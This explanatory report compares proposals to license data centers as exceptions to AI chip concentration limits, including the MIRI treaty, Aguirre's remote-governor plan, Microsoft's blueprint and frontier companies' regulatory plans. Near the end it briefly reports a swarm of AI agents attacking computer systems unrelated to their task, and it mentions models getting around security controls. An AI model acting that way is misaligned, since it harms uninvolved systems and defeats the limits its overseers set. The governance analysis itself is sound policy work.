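# Licensed data centers as the exception to limits on AI chip concentration

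## What a licensed exception is and how computing capacity is measured

Some proposals to limit AI development would forbid anyone to gather more than a set number of AI chips in one place, except in data centers that hold a license and admit inspectors. The general ban is a *concentration limit*. A data center that may lawfully exceed it is a *licensed facility*, and the company or public body responsible for it is the *licensee*. No country has such a system in full. If one did, the big AI services would depend on the exception, because they already run on clusters thousands of times larger than the lowest proposed limits.

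*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a low limit, equal to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the race toward AI far beyond human ability. Under the treaty, a university department with two servers of eight H100s each would need no one's permission. If it installed a third server in the same building, it would have to either declare the site to an international body and let inspectors in, or move the machines to a data center that already had inspectors and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

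### Chips, operations and clusters

AI chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own, and these differ a good deal in speed. A limit on the number of chips would favor whoever owned the fast ones, so capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing performance of one H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the hardware behind AI, calculates this by dividing the peak number of operations a chip performs each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows about six of them. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower than the H100. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales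 Documentation*, two Amazon sites that serve the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million of these chips in January 2026, when no single site anywhere exceeded 470,000 H100-equivalents. The 1.3 million chips therefore came to at most 940,000 H100-equivalents.

Definitions of the unit vary slightly. Scher and colleagues count operations on 16-bit numbers, of which an H100 performs 990 trillion a second. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations. The choice seldom matters, because a chip usually performs twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Another measure, total processing performance, builds this in:

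total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The 2 is there because each step is two operations. For the H100 the result is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

These measurements all rely on specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy for real performance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory also matters in training, though they think it matters less than speed. Chip makers could also design chips to get around a legal definition of capacity. They have already designed chips to fit US export controls, including Nvidia's H800 and H20 and AMD's MI308X, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

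Capacity is the speed at which chips can compute, while the size of a training run is the total amount of work, usually counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That would take one H100 running at half its 16-bit peak about 190 years, and sixteen of them twelve years. The largest data center now in operation could in principle do it in a little over an hour, if a single run could use the whole site. The proposals would limit the concentration of chips because scattered chips can't do this much work in a useful time unless someone connects them.

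Definitions of a single cluster differ. Under the MIRI draft, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone networks them to work on a job together. Read literally, three tenants who each keep one eight-chip server in the same rented building would jointly exceed the limit. Epoch AI instead groups buildings by shared owner or operator, and counts those less than about 10 km apart as one data center even if no network connects them. Neither definition is sure to cover a whole training run. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry. A license that covered one address would miss part of such a run.

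Training is the computation that creates or changes a model. Inference is running a finished model to produce output for users or the developer. The same accelerators can do both. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the rest for inference for around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A license that restricted only large training runs would therefore leave much of a developer's research unrestricted, while one that restricted all heavy use of accelerators would also stop the developer from serving its users.

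### The parts of a licensing regime

Any such regime needs a threshold and a body that can grant licenses, set their conditions and adjust the threshold as technology changes. In the MIRI draft, that body is a technical agency under a council whose initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. A single country could use a domestic regulator instead. The draft calls facilities "declared" rather than "licensed", but the effect is much the same because a large cluster outside a declared and monitored facility would be unlawful.

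License conditions define what the machines may do. They might permit inference on existing models and forbid training above some number of FLOP, or require approval for each run. To check compliance, inspectors start with an inventory of the chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would file a register of the chips in its large clusters, with their locations, serial numbers and connections, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Inspectors would also have continuous physical access to the machines, at least at first.

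Many large sites serve customers other than their owner, so a license must also impose duties regarding those customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four duties for compute providers, the companies that make accelerators available to others. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of how much each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and restrict access for those who break the rules. The paper compares providers to banks, which must identify their clients and act against illicit flows of money. A license should also include a customer cap, which limits the capacity that one customer may use. Without a cap, a developer who is not allowed to own 17 chips could rent 100,000 from a licensed provider, which would largely defeat the concentration limit.

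A regulator could sanction a licensee by ordering it to pause a training run, fining it, or revoking its license. Without the license, the facility could no longer lawfully operate above the limit. The MIRI draft's enforcement measures between states start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offending project.

### Why not a plain ban

A ban without exceptions would end most AI services in their present form. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To stay within a limit of 16 per cluster, it would have to split that capacity into roughly 109,000 installations, each in a different building. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using existing systems, which requires some large clusters to keep running.

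The other reason is that chips are easier to detect when a rule pushes them into a few large, known sites. According to notes to another version of the treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, data centers of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 are probably also fairly easy. In the same notes, the difficulty is unclear at 1,000 chips, and detection is expected to become quite difficult below 100.

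Epoch AI's own work partly supports this. By September 2026 its researchers had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They used satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and had no government powers. Some of the remaining capacity is missing because Epoch AI leaves out smaller sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a threshold for inclusion of roughly 100 megawatts at full size, with a lower one outside the United States.

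Consolidation would matter less if mechanisms on the chips let inspectors reliably check their use from a distance. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that sufficiently secure mechanisms were still two to five years away. Until they exist, inspectors have to know where the chips are and be able to reach them. This doesn't require state ownership. In the MIRI draft, large data centers stay in place and privately owned, and only smaller collections of chips might have to move.

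Scher and colleagues concede that the exception would shorten the warning before a violation. A government that keeps large clusters running under inspection could expel the inspectors and quickly begin a forbidden training run. If the world had dismantled its accelerators and the factories that make them, the same government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce. A reader who doubts this political forecast has a reason to prefer a ban without exceptions, regardless of the services lost.

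### Who would need a license

At the five sites that Epoch AI ranks as the largest by computing capacity in November 2026, the owner of the cluster is seldom its only user. The information about users comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
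| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects its figures for electrical capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents. If that trend continued and a regulator took two years to write conditions for the largest site, a site ten times larger would exist by the time the conditions were finished.

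Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. A licensing body with authority over five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's accelerators. Those accelerators have very mixed uses. Google, for example, divides its chips among its research laboratory Google DeepMind, outside cloud customers, and products such as search and ad ranking.

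Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale mainly rent out accelerators, sometimes to larger cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from such companies and then rents it to its own customers. At the Start Campus site in Sines, Portugal, Epoch AI lists Nscale as the owner and Microsoft as the user, so a Microsoft customer there could be three contracts away from the company that runs the building.

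Licensing is harder when the data center company is a landlord. Firms such as QTS, Vantage and STACK Infrastructure lease out space and power, and their tenants bring the computers. Epoch AI projects that one QTS site in Cedar Rapids will reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, but its data don't list an owner or a user for the chips. A landlord can admit an inspector and cut the power, but it can see little of what the machines compute. Joint ventures also complicate licensing, because outside investors may own part of a site that people associate with one technology company. A license would have to name a single party responsible for the whole site.

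Some AI developers, such as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), own their sites. SpaceXAI built the Colossus data centers for its own models and now rents capacity to competitors, which makes it a compute provider too. Heim and colleagues would extend providers' duties to in-house use, so that a company could not escape them by declaring that it has no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so under most designs they would be customers of licensees and hold no license themselves. They are among the developers that a concentration limit is chiefly meant to restrain, but it would affect them only through their suppliers' duties.

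### Four questions for any design

Designing a workable exception requires deciding how much capacity one customer may use and how a license meant to restrain training can allow inference for a billion people. It also requires knowing what oversight operators would accept and inspectors could carry out, and whether a government would actually revoke the license of a site like those in the table.

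The evidence on these questions differs in kind. Customer caps have partial precedents in US export licenses and in reporting rules for cloud companies. The computing capacity needed for inference can be calculated from the number of users and the speed of the chips. The evidence on oversight consists of draft treaties, company statements and technical tests of whether an outsider can tell one workload from another. There is no direct evidence on revocation because no one has yet held such a license, and the nearest substitute is how regulators have acted in other industries with very expensive plants.

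## What draft treaties and policy plans say about permitted facilities

The most complete rules for permitted facilities are in draft treaties and policy plans that no government has adopted. Readers can check whether a draft's deadlines fit together, who decides, and what a determined owner could still do, but not whether anyone would comply. When Scher and colleagues published a conference version of the MIRI agreement in July 2026, they wrote that the political will to adopt it still did not exist.

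### Article V of the MIRI agreement

Article V requires clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in declared sites. Governments should try to keep other kinds of computers out of these sites, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues don't require this separation, since mixed sites are common today. Inspectors must be able to reach the sites, which could, for instance, be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. A government may not declare more sites than can be monitored, and it must use fewer if the agency asks.

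Owners of smaller collections of chips may keep them where they are, but may not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone buys up loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale but left it out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters.

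Governments have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find, list and consolidate their clusters, and to file the first register. Inspectors may accompany the domestic authorities as they do this. Anyone who wants to move chips later must give the 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the agency has certified their destruction. Without that rule, an owner could report chips as broken and repair them elsewhere.

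An appendix to the agreement would allow privately owned chips to stay in data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents if the operators can fit those sites with security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, and governments could offer compensation. The appendix is less clear about clusters between 1,000 and 10,000.

Other articles set out what a declared site may do. It may run existing models, and it may train new ones without permission up to 10^22 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. The developer must show the agency its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP is forbidden, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP is also forbidden.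 If the agency can't establish what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which is unusual, and makes the quality of the monitoring methods very important to operators.

As a licensing law, the agreement would have a large gap, because it binds governments and Article V has no procedure for a company to apply for permission or lose it. The closest things to revocation are the duty to switch off unverifiable chips and the council's power to make a country give up hardware. Domestic law would have to supply the missing procedures. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues point to the separate act the United States passed in 1998 to bring its companies into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

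### Why 16 chips

The limit comes from a calculation about training time. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips train on 8-bit numbers at half of their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, an owner who stays under the limit can reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the forbidden level. Training on 16-bit numbers would double both times.

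There are also practical reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agency might still have to reduce it to 8. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the limit at 16 and compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

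Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and less than one after three. They conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is their main reason for also banning research into better training methods. The case for a limit of 16 therefore depends on a research ban, which seems harder to police than a data center.

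Enforcement also gets weaker near the limit. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the substations and the waste heat. A cluster of 16 needs only about 11 kilowatts. According to the appendix, neither satellite images nor power monitoring helps to find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sting operations and informers in the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16.

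The proposal also describes a staged version, in which governments would declare and centralize sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later, as inspectors build up capacity. It compares this to the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. However, staging would give states more time to hide chips.

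The appendix's timetable doesn't match Article V. Monitoring begins on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. The smallest clusters have until the second year, long after the 120 days in the treaty text. Starting with the largest clusters is sensible because they could reach 10^24 FLOP soonest. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do so in under three hours, one of 1,000 in 12 days, and one of 100 in 117 days. But the delay for the smallest clusters is a problem, because the owner of 99 unregistered chips could complete about five forbidden training runs between day 100 and the end of the second year.

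### The earlier draft

MIRI's agreement developed from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier draft has the same limit of 16, the same 120-day period and the same register. According to a footnote, 16 is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in the book.

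The main difference is in who decides. The earlier draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones, which usually decides by majority. The later agreement gives the United States and China each a veto.

This matters most for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Under the earlier draft, eight countries could send inspectors to a site in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. Under the later one, the country that owns the site could block the visit if it sits on the council. The other country would then have only its own intelligence services and the inspectors already posted at declared sites, who are of little use against an undeclared one. Scher and colleagues evidently think that neither government would accept being outvoted on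 this. They may be right, but the veto makes the two countries with the most advanced AI the hardest to inspect.

The later version is stricter for operators. It requires the agency's approval for chip transfers, which the agency could only monitor under the earlier draft. The earlier draft let a developer start a monitored training run if the agency had not replied within 30 days, unless the agency had asked for more time. Under the later version, no reply counts as a refusal. The later version also adds to the possible monitoring tools a mechanism that would let the council disable chips remotely.

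### Permission from a distance

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, proposes a much looser exception. It would cap the training behind any AI system at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Oversight would mostly happen without on-site inspections. Any fast-connected cluster above 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, which would receive measurements from the hardware and approve further computation in installments. The governor could stop a cluster by withholding the next approval.

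A footnote in *How to not build AGI*, the Keep the Future Human chapter that contains the proposal, equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. One B200 would then count as ten H100s, which suggests that the B200 figure is for operations on numbers with fewer bits. A law would have to specify the number format, or the threshold would shift with every generation of chips.

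Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how such a system could start. The US government would first ask companies to pause the largest training runs. Within about a year, it would require them to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP and require chip makers to build the permission system into their chips. A treaty and an international agency would come later. Developers would also need approval based on each system's risk, with the strictest conditions for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous.

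| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | About 1,000 H100s per cluster |
| Licensing body | Technical agency under a US–China council | New agency under a council of 15 | National regulator, later an international agency |
| Permitted uses | Running existing models; approved training up to 10^24 FLOP | The same, with approval by default after 30 days | Training up to 10^27 FLOP and running systems up to 10^20 FLOP per second, with safety conditions |
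| Inspection | Continuous, on site | Continuous, on site | Remote measurements from the chips |
| Ownership | Private | Private | Private, with strong government control over use |
| Sanction | Switching off chips, giving up hardware, trade sanctions, force as a last resort | The same | Withheld permission, legal liability, court orders |

A permitted facility would mainly run old models under the MIRI agreement, but it could keep training new ones under Aguirre's plan, because the plan's limit of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used for a single system when he wrote.

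The two sides also disagree about whether the hardware is ready. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version, like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around the security of current chips. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might try to evade the controls. Aguirre relies on the cooperation of a handful of large companies with reputations and assets to lose, while Scher and colleagues have to convince two governments that expect each other to cheat. Remote permission could therefore be good enough for a domestic license but fail between rival states.

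ControlAI, a campaign group, takes a third approach in *A Narrow Path*. The first of the plan's three phases aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, and the whole plan is meant to deal with the danger for at least 20 years. starship006 (2024), in *Critique of The Narrow Path*, lists four conditions that the plan's policies are supposed to secure: no AIs that improve AIs, none that can break out of their environment, none that are "unbounded", and a limit on their general intelligence. The blogger finds these conditions fairly costly and expects the necessary measures to be unpopular. The conditions are also difficult to write into a license as they stand, because an inspector can count chips but can't tell from examining a machine whether the model on it could escape.

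Aguirre describes the ControlAI plan as more centralized than his own because it would put all frontier AI development into a single international body. He would support it too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his plan. Only the international body would hold the exception to the chip limits, and private companies could not apply for it.

### Are a few large sites easier to control?

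All of these plans rely on the physical bulk of AI hardware. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also argues that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

The argument holds up well for the number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. An agency of ordinary size could put people in all 86 sites that Epoch AI has mapped.

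The argument is weaker for the sites governments most want to hide. MIRI's agreement lets the agency monitor sensitive data centers, such as those of armies and intelligence services, with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues say this makes the agreement easier to accept but admit that it could look unfair. It also gives a government planning a secret project a reason to put it in a military building, where foreign inspectors might see the least.

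Scher and colleagues argue that a government is less likely to cheat if others could quickly destroy or switch off its chips, and consolidation lets them know where the chips are. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In these cases, strong states attacked a weaker one. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so under this agreement China would have to deter the United States. The Iranian cases give no reason to think its threat would be credible. The remote switch wouldn't help either, since the council can use it only when both members agree.

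A government might comply to get access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four institutions for governing advanced AI and treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive to take part in each. The MIRI agreement offers the same incentive by letting only members buy chips. This should work on most countries, because they depend on imported chips. It gives the United States much less reason to join, since American companies design most of the chips.

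### The breakout objection

Scher and colleagues concede that a country that keeps its chips can break the agreement quickly, but they also present consolidation as a way to limit breakout, meaning an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Consolidation puts chips in known locations, which lets others respond sooner, but the large clusters also let a violator finish sooner. Whether it limits breakout depends on whether others can respond before the violator succeeds.

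Under the agreement, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, the government has another 24 hours to open the site. These deadlines are concerning because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about fifty training runs of 10^24 FLOP each in those six days.

That comparison is too harsh in two ways. Inspectors at a declared site would know at once if they were expelled, and the agreement lets members skip the usual steps in an emergency. Also, the 10^24 FLOP threshold is deliberately set below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous. If the dangerous level were 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's cap, the same cluster would need about four months to reach it, enough time for diplomacy and sanctions. But that warning time can disappear within a few years as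 larger sites are built. The largest site listed in November 2026 would need only about eight days, if a single run could use all of it.

Scher and colleagues count on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning, and the agreement includes some technical measures that would help. The council may limit yearly chip production to prevent countries from stockpiling. The agency may also require connections between chips that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them with 2025 methods. A violator would have to rewire the site before training, which would lengthen the warning, though presumably by much less than destroying the chips would. Their case still depends mainly on how quickly governments would act, which can't be determined from the text of a treaty.

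### The exception as a tool of control

A government that decides who may run large computers has a new form of power over companies and citizens. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay about licenses for AI models, argues that enforcement would require "extraordinary powers" unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. It adds that licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper, and would strengthen the few big companies that already dominate the market. The last point also applies to licensed data centers. Under the MIRI agreement, owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into someone else's building, and the companies that run large data centers are the obvious hosts.

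Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that having no agreement would be worse. In that case, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Aguirre admits that his system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. He would let the governor measure computing but not access data or models, and suggests that each permission could require joint approval from several governors.

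The strength of these replies depends on whether and when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it within a few years may well accept a powerful inspectorate as the smaller danger, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would gain very little by accepting one. Aguirre's safeguards are worth having under either view, because they limit what the governor can learn and do. Scher and colleagues also mention multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as ways to prevent abuse of power at home, but only as examples of what governments could add.

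The later MIRI agreement would give the United States and China more power over other members than the draft it replaced. The two could agree to disable chips in any other member's data centers, but neither could disable the other's chips without its consent. A country such as France, which would have had a permanent seat under the earlier draft, would have to trust both of them.

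## What AI companies have asked for and which oversight they accept

Researchers and campaigners wrote the draft treaties, but the companies that licensing would cover have also published plans. In May 2023, Microsoft asked governments to license AI data centers. Most later company plans would regulate models, not data centers or chips. Model rules apply when a developer wants to train or release a model, while a facility license binds whoever runs the machines, including a cloud company that has never developed a model. A developer that accepts outside tests of its models therefore hasn't agreed to data center inspections, and it often doesn't own the data center it uses.

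### Microsoft's blueprint

In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed leaving applications such as chatbots and lending software mostly to existing law. For example, a bank may not discriminate when it grants mortgages, whether or not software helps it decide. For a small class of "highly capable" models, he wanted a new agency and two kinds of license, one for the models and one for the data centers they depend on.

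To get a model license, a developer would notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test the model, and keep monitoring it after release. Smith would at first use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models need a license. He thought this measure was imperfect and unlikely to last, and wanted to replace it with a test of what a model can do.

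Smith argued that the agency could not enforce model licenses effectively without also licensing the data centers. He compared this to the licensing of telecommunications networks. An applicant would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complies with export controls. After that it would have continuing duties:

- It would protect the models on its machines from attack, and exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator.
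- In sensitive uses, it would check which customers have access to a model.
- It would help the government enforce export controls.
- If an AI system controlled something like an electricity grid, the operator would need its own means of intervening in case the developer's safeguards failed.

Smith calls the last of these a safety brake, after the elevator brake Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854. Under Smith's proposal, AI systems that control critical infrastructure could run only in licensed data centers.

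The know-your-customer scheme, which Smith calls KY3C, extends the banking rule in three ways. Developers must know their cloud by running their models only in licensed data centers. The company that deals directly with a customer must know that customer. The public must be able to know its content through labels on AI-generated video and audio. Smith also suggests, only as one possible approach, that operators report any heavy use of computing that looks like a large training run, so that the regulator can investigate. This reporting is the part of the scheme most useful for a concentration limit.

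Unlike the exception in the draft treaties, Smith's proposed license depends on which models run in a building, not on how many chips the building holds. A company with 100,000 accelerators that ran only small models wouldn't need one. The duties he proposes for operators don't include limiting how much a customer may rent or admitting inspectors, and he doesn't explain how the agency would withdraw a license.

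The blueprint is also unclear about whether a data center used only for training needs a license. A diagram requires one for "training and deployment", but the pledge in the text covers data centers used for "testing or deployment". OpenAI trained GPT-4 at a site in Iowa that Microsoft had built exclusively for it, with more than 10,000 GPUs, while Microsoft serves the model from data centers in several countries. Under the pledge's wording, the Iowa site might not have needed a license.

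### From licenses to voluntary cooperation

Smith was endorsing a call that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made to the Senate nine days earlier. Altman wanted an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. A few days after Altman spoke, OpenAI's leaders also proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect systems and require audits for projects above a threshold of capability or computing. Both proposals would regulate projects, and so in practice the companies that run them. OpenAI didn't say whether "inspect systems" meant entering data centers.

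In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that would create an independent licensing body. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register and obtain a license. The license would require them to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. Smith welcomed the framework when he testified that month and repeated his case for licensing and safety brakes. However, the framework omitted Microsoft's most unusual proposal, a separate license for data centers.

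Congress passed neither version, and OpenAI moved away from licensing. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill on safety measures for the largest models, arguing that Congress should set such rules. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Blumenthal and Hawley pursued a narrower bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced models they had not submitted to a federal testing program.

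Anthropic, by contrast, had not made licensing its main demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company thought rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably miss the real dangers. It supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough.

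### Power to block a model

That month Amodei asked for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published the details with the essay, in its Advanced AI Framework.

The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and notify an agency of critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish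 a review.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to block models than Amodei's comparison to aircraft suggests. The framework lists options for governments to choose from. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only through the courts. Another would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, so it could not block a model that the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both called safe.

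The only licenses under discussion are for evaluators, not facilities. Developers must secure the infrastructure they train on, but the companies that own it have no duties, and the financial thresholds would leave some large clusters unsupervised. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days. At their mid-2025 prices, these chips would cost a little over $300 million. A company that owned them would have 625 times the capacity MIRI would allow without a declaration, but could still fall outside Anthropic's framework if its revenue and research spending were too low.

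OpenAI again called for mandatory rules at about the same time, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation. It would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, the government's main evaluator of powerful models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, found that OpenAI had specified the parts that override state law in far more detail than the methods for measuring danger, on which the rest of the blueprint depends. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI asked Congress in September to require measures including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. All of these are duties developers would have regarding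 their models.

Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). MIRI's agreement uses a similar incentive, since only members of the agreement could buy chips. Altman would instead withhold AI services, which a country with its own chips could do without.

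In July 2026 Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The leading developers would pay for the body, and independent members would hold a majority on its board.

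Hassabis's proposed body has been compared to FINRA, which registers brokerage firms and can expel them. A body that copied FINRA closely would license companies, but Hassabis's, as reported, would test models. Nothing in the reported plan would require a license for Google's own data centers.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) finds that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they differ mainly in how much power they would give the federal government. For a concentration limit, it matters more that all three would control models at the point of release, because a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before such a rule applied.

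### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

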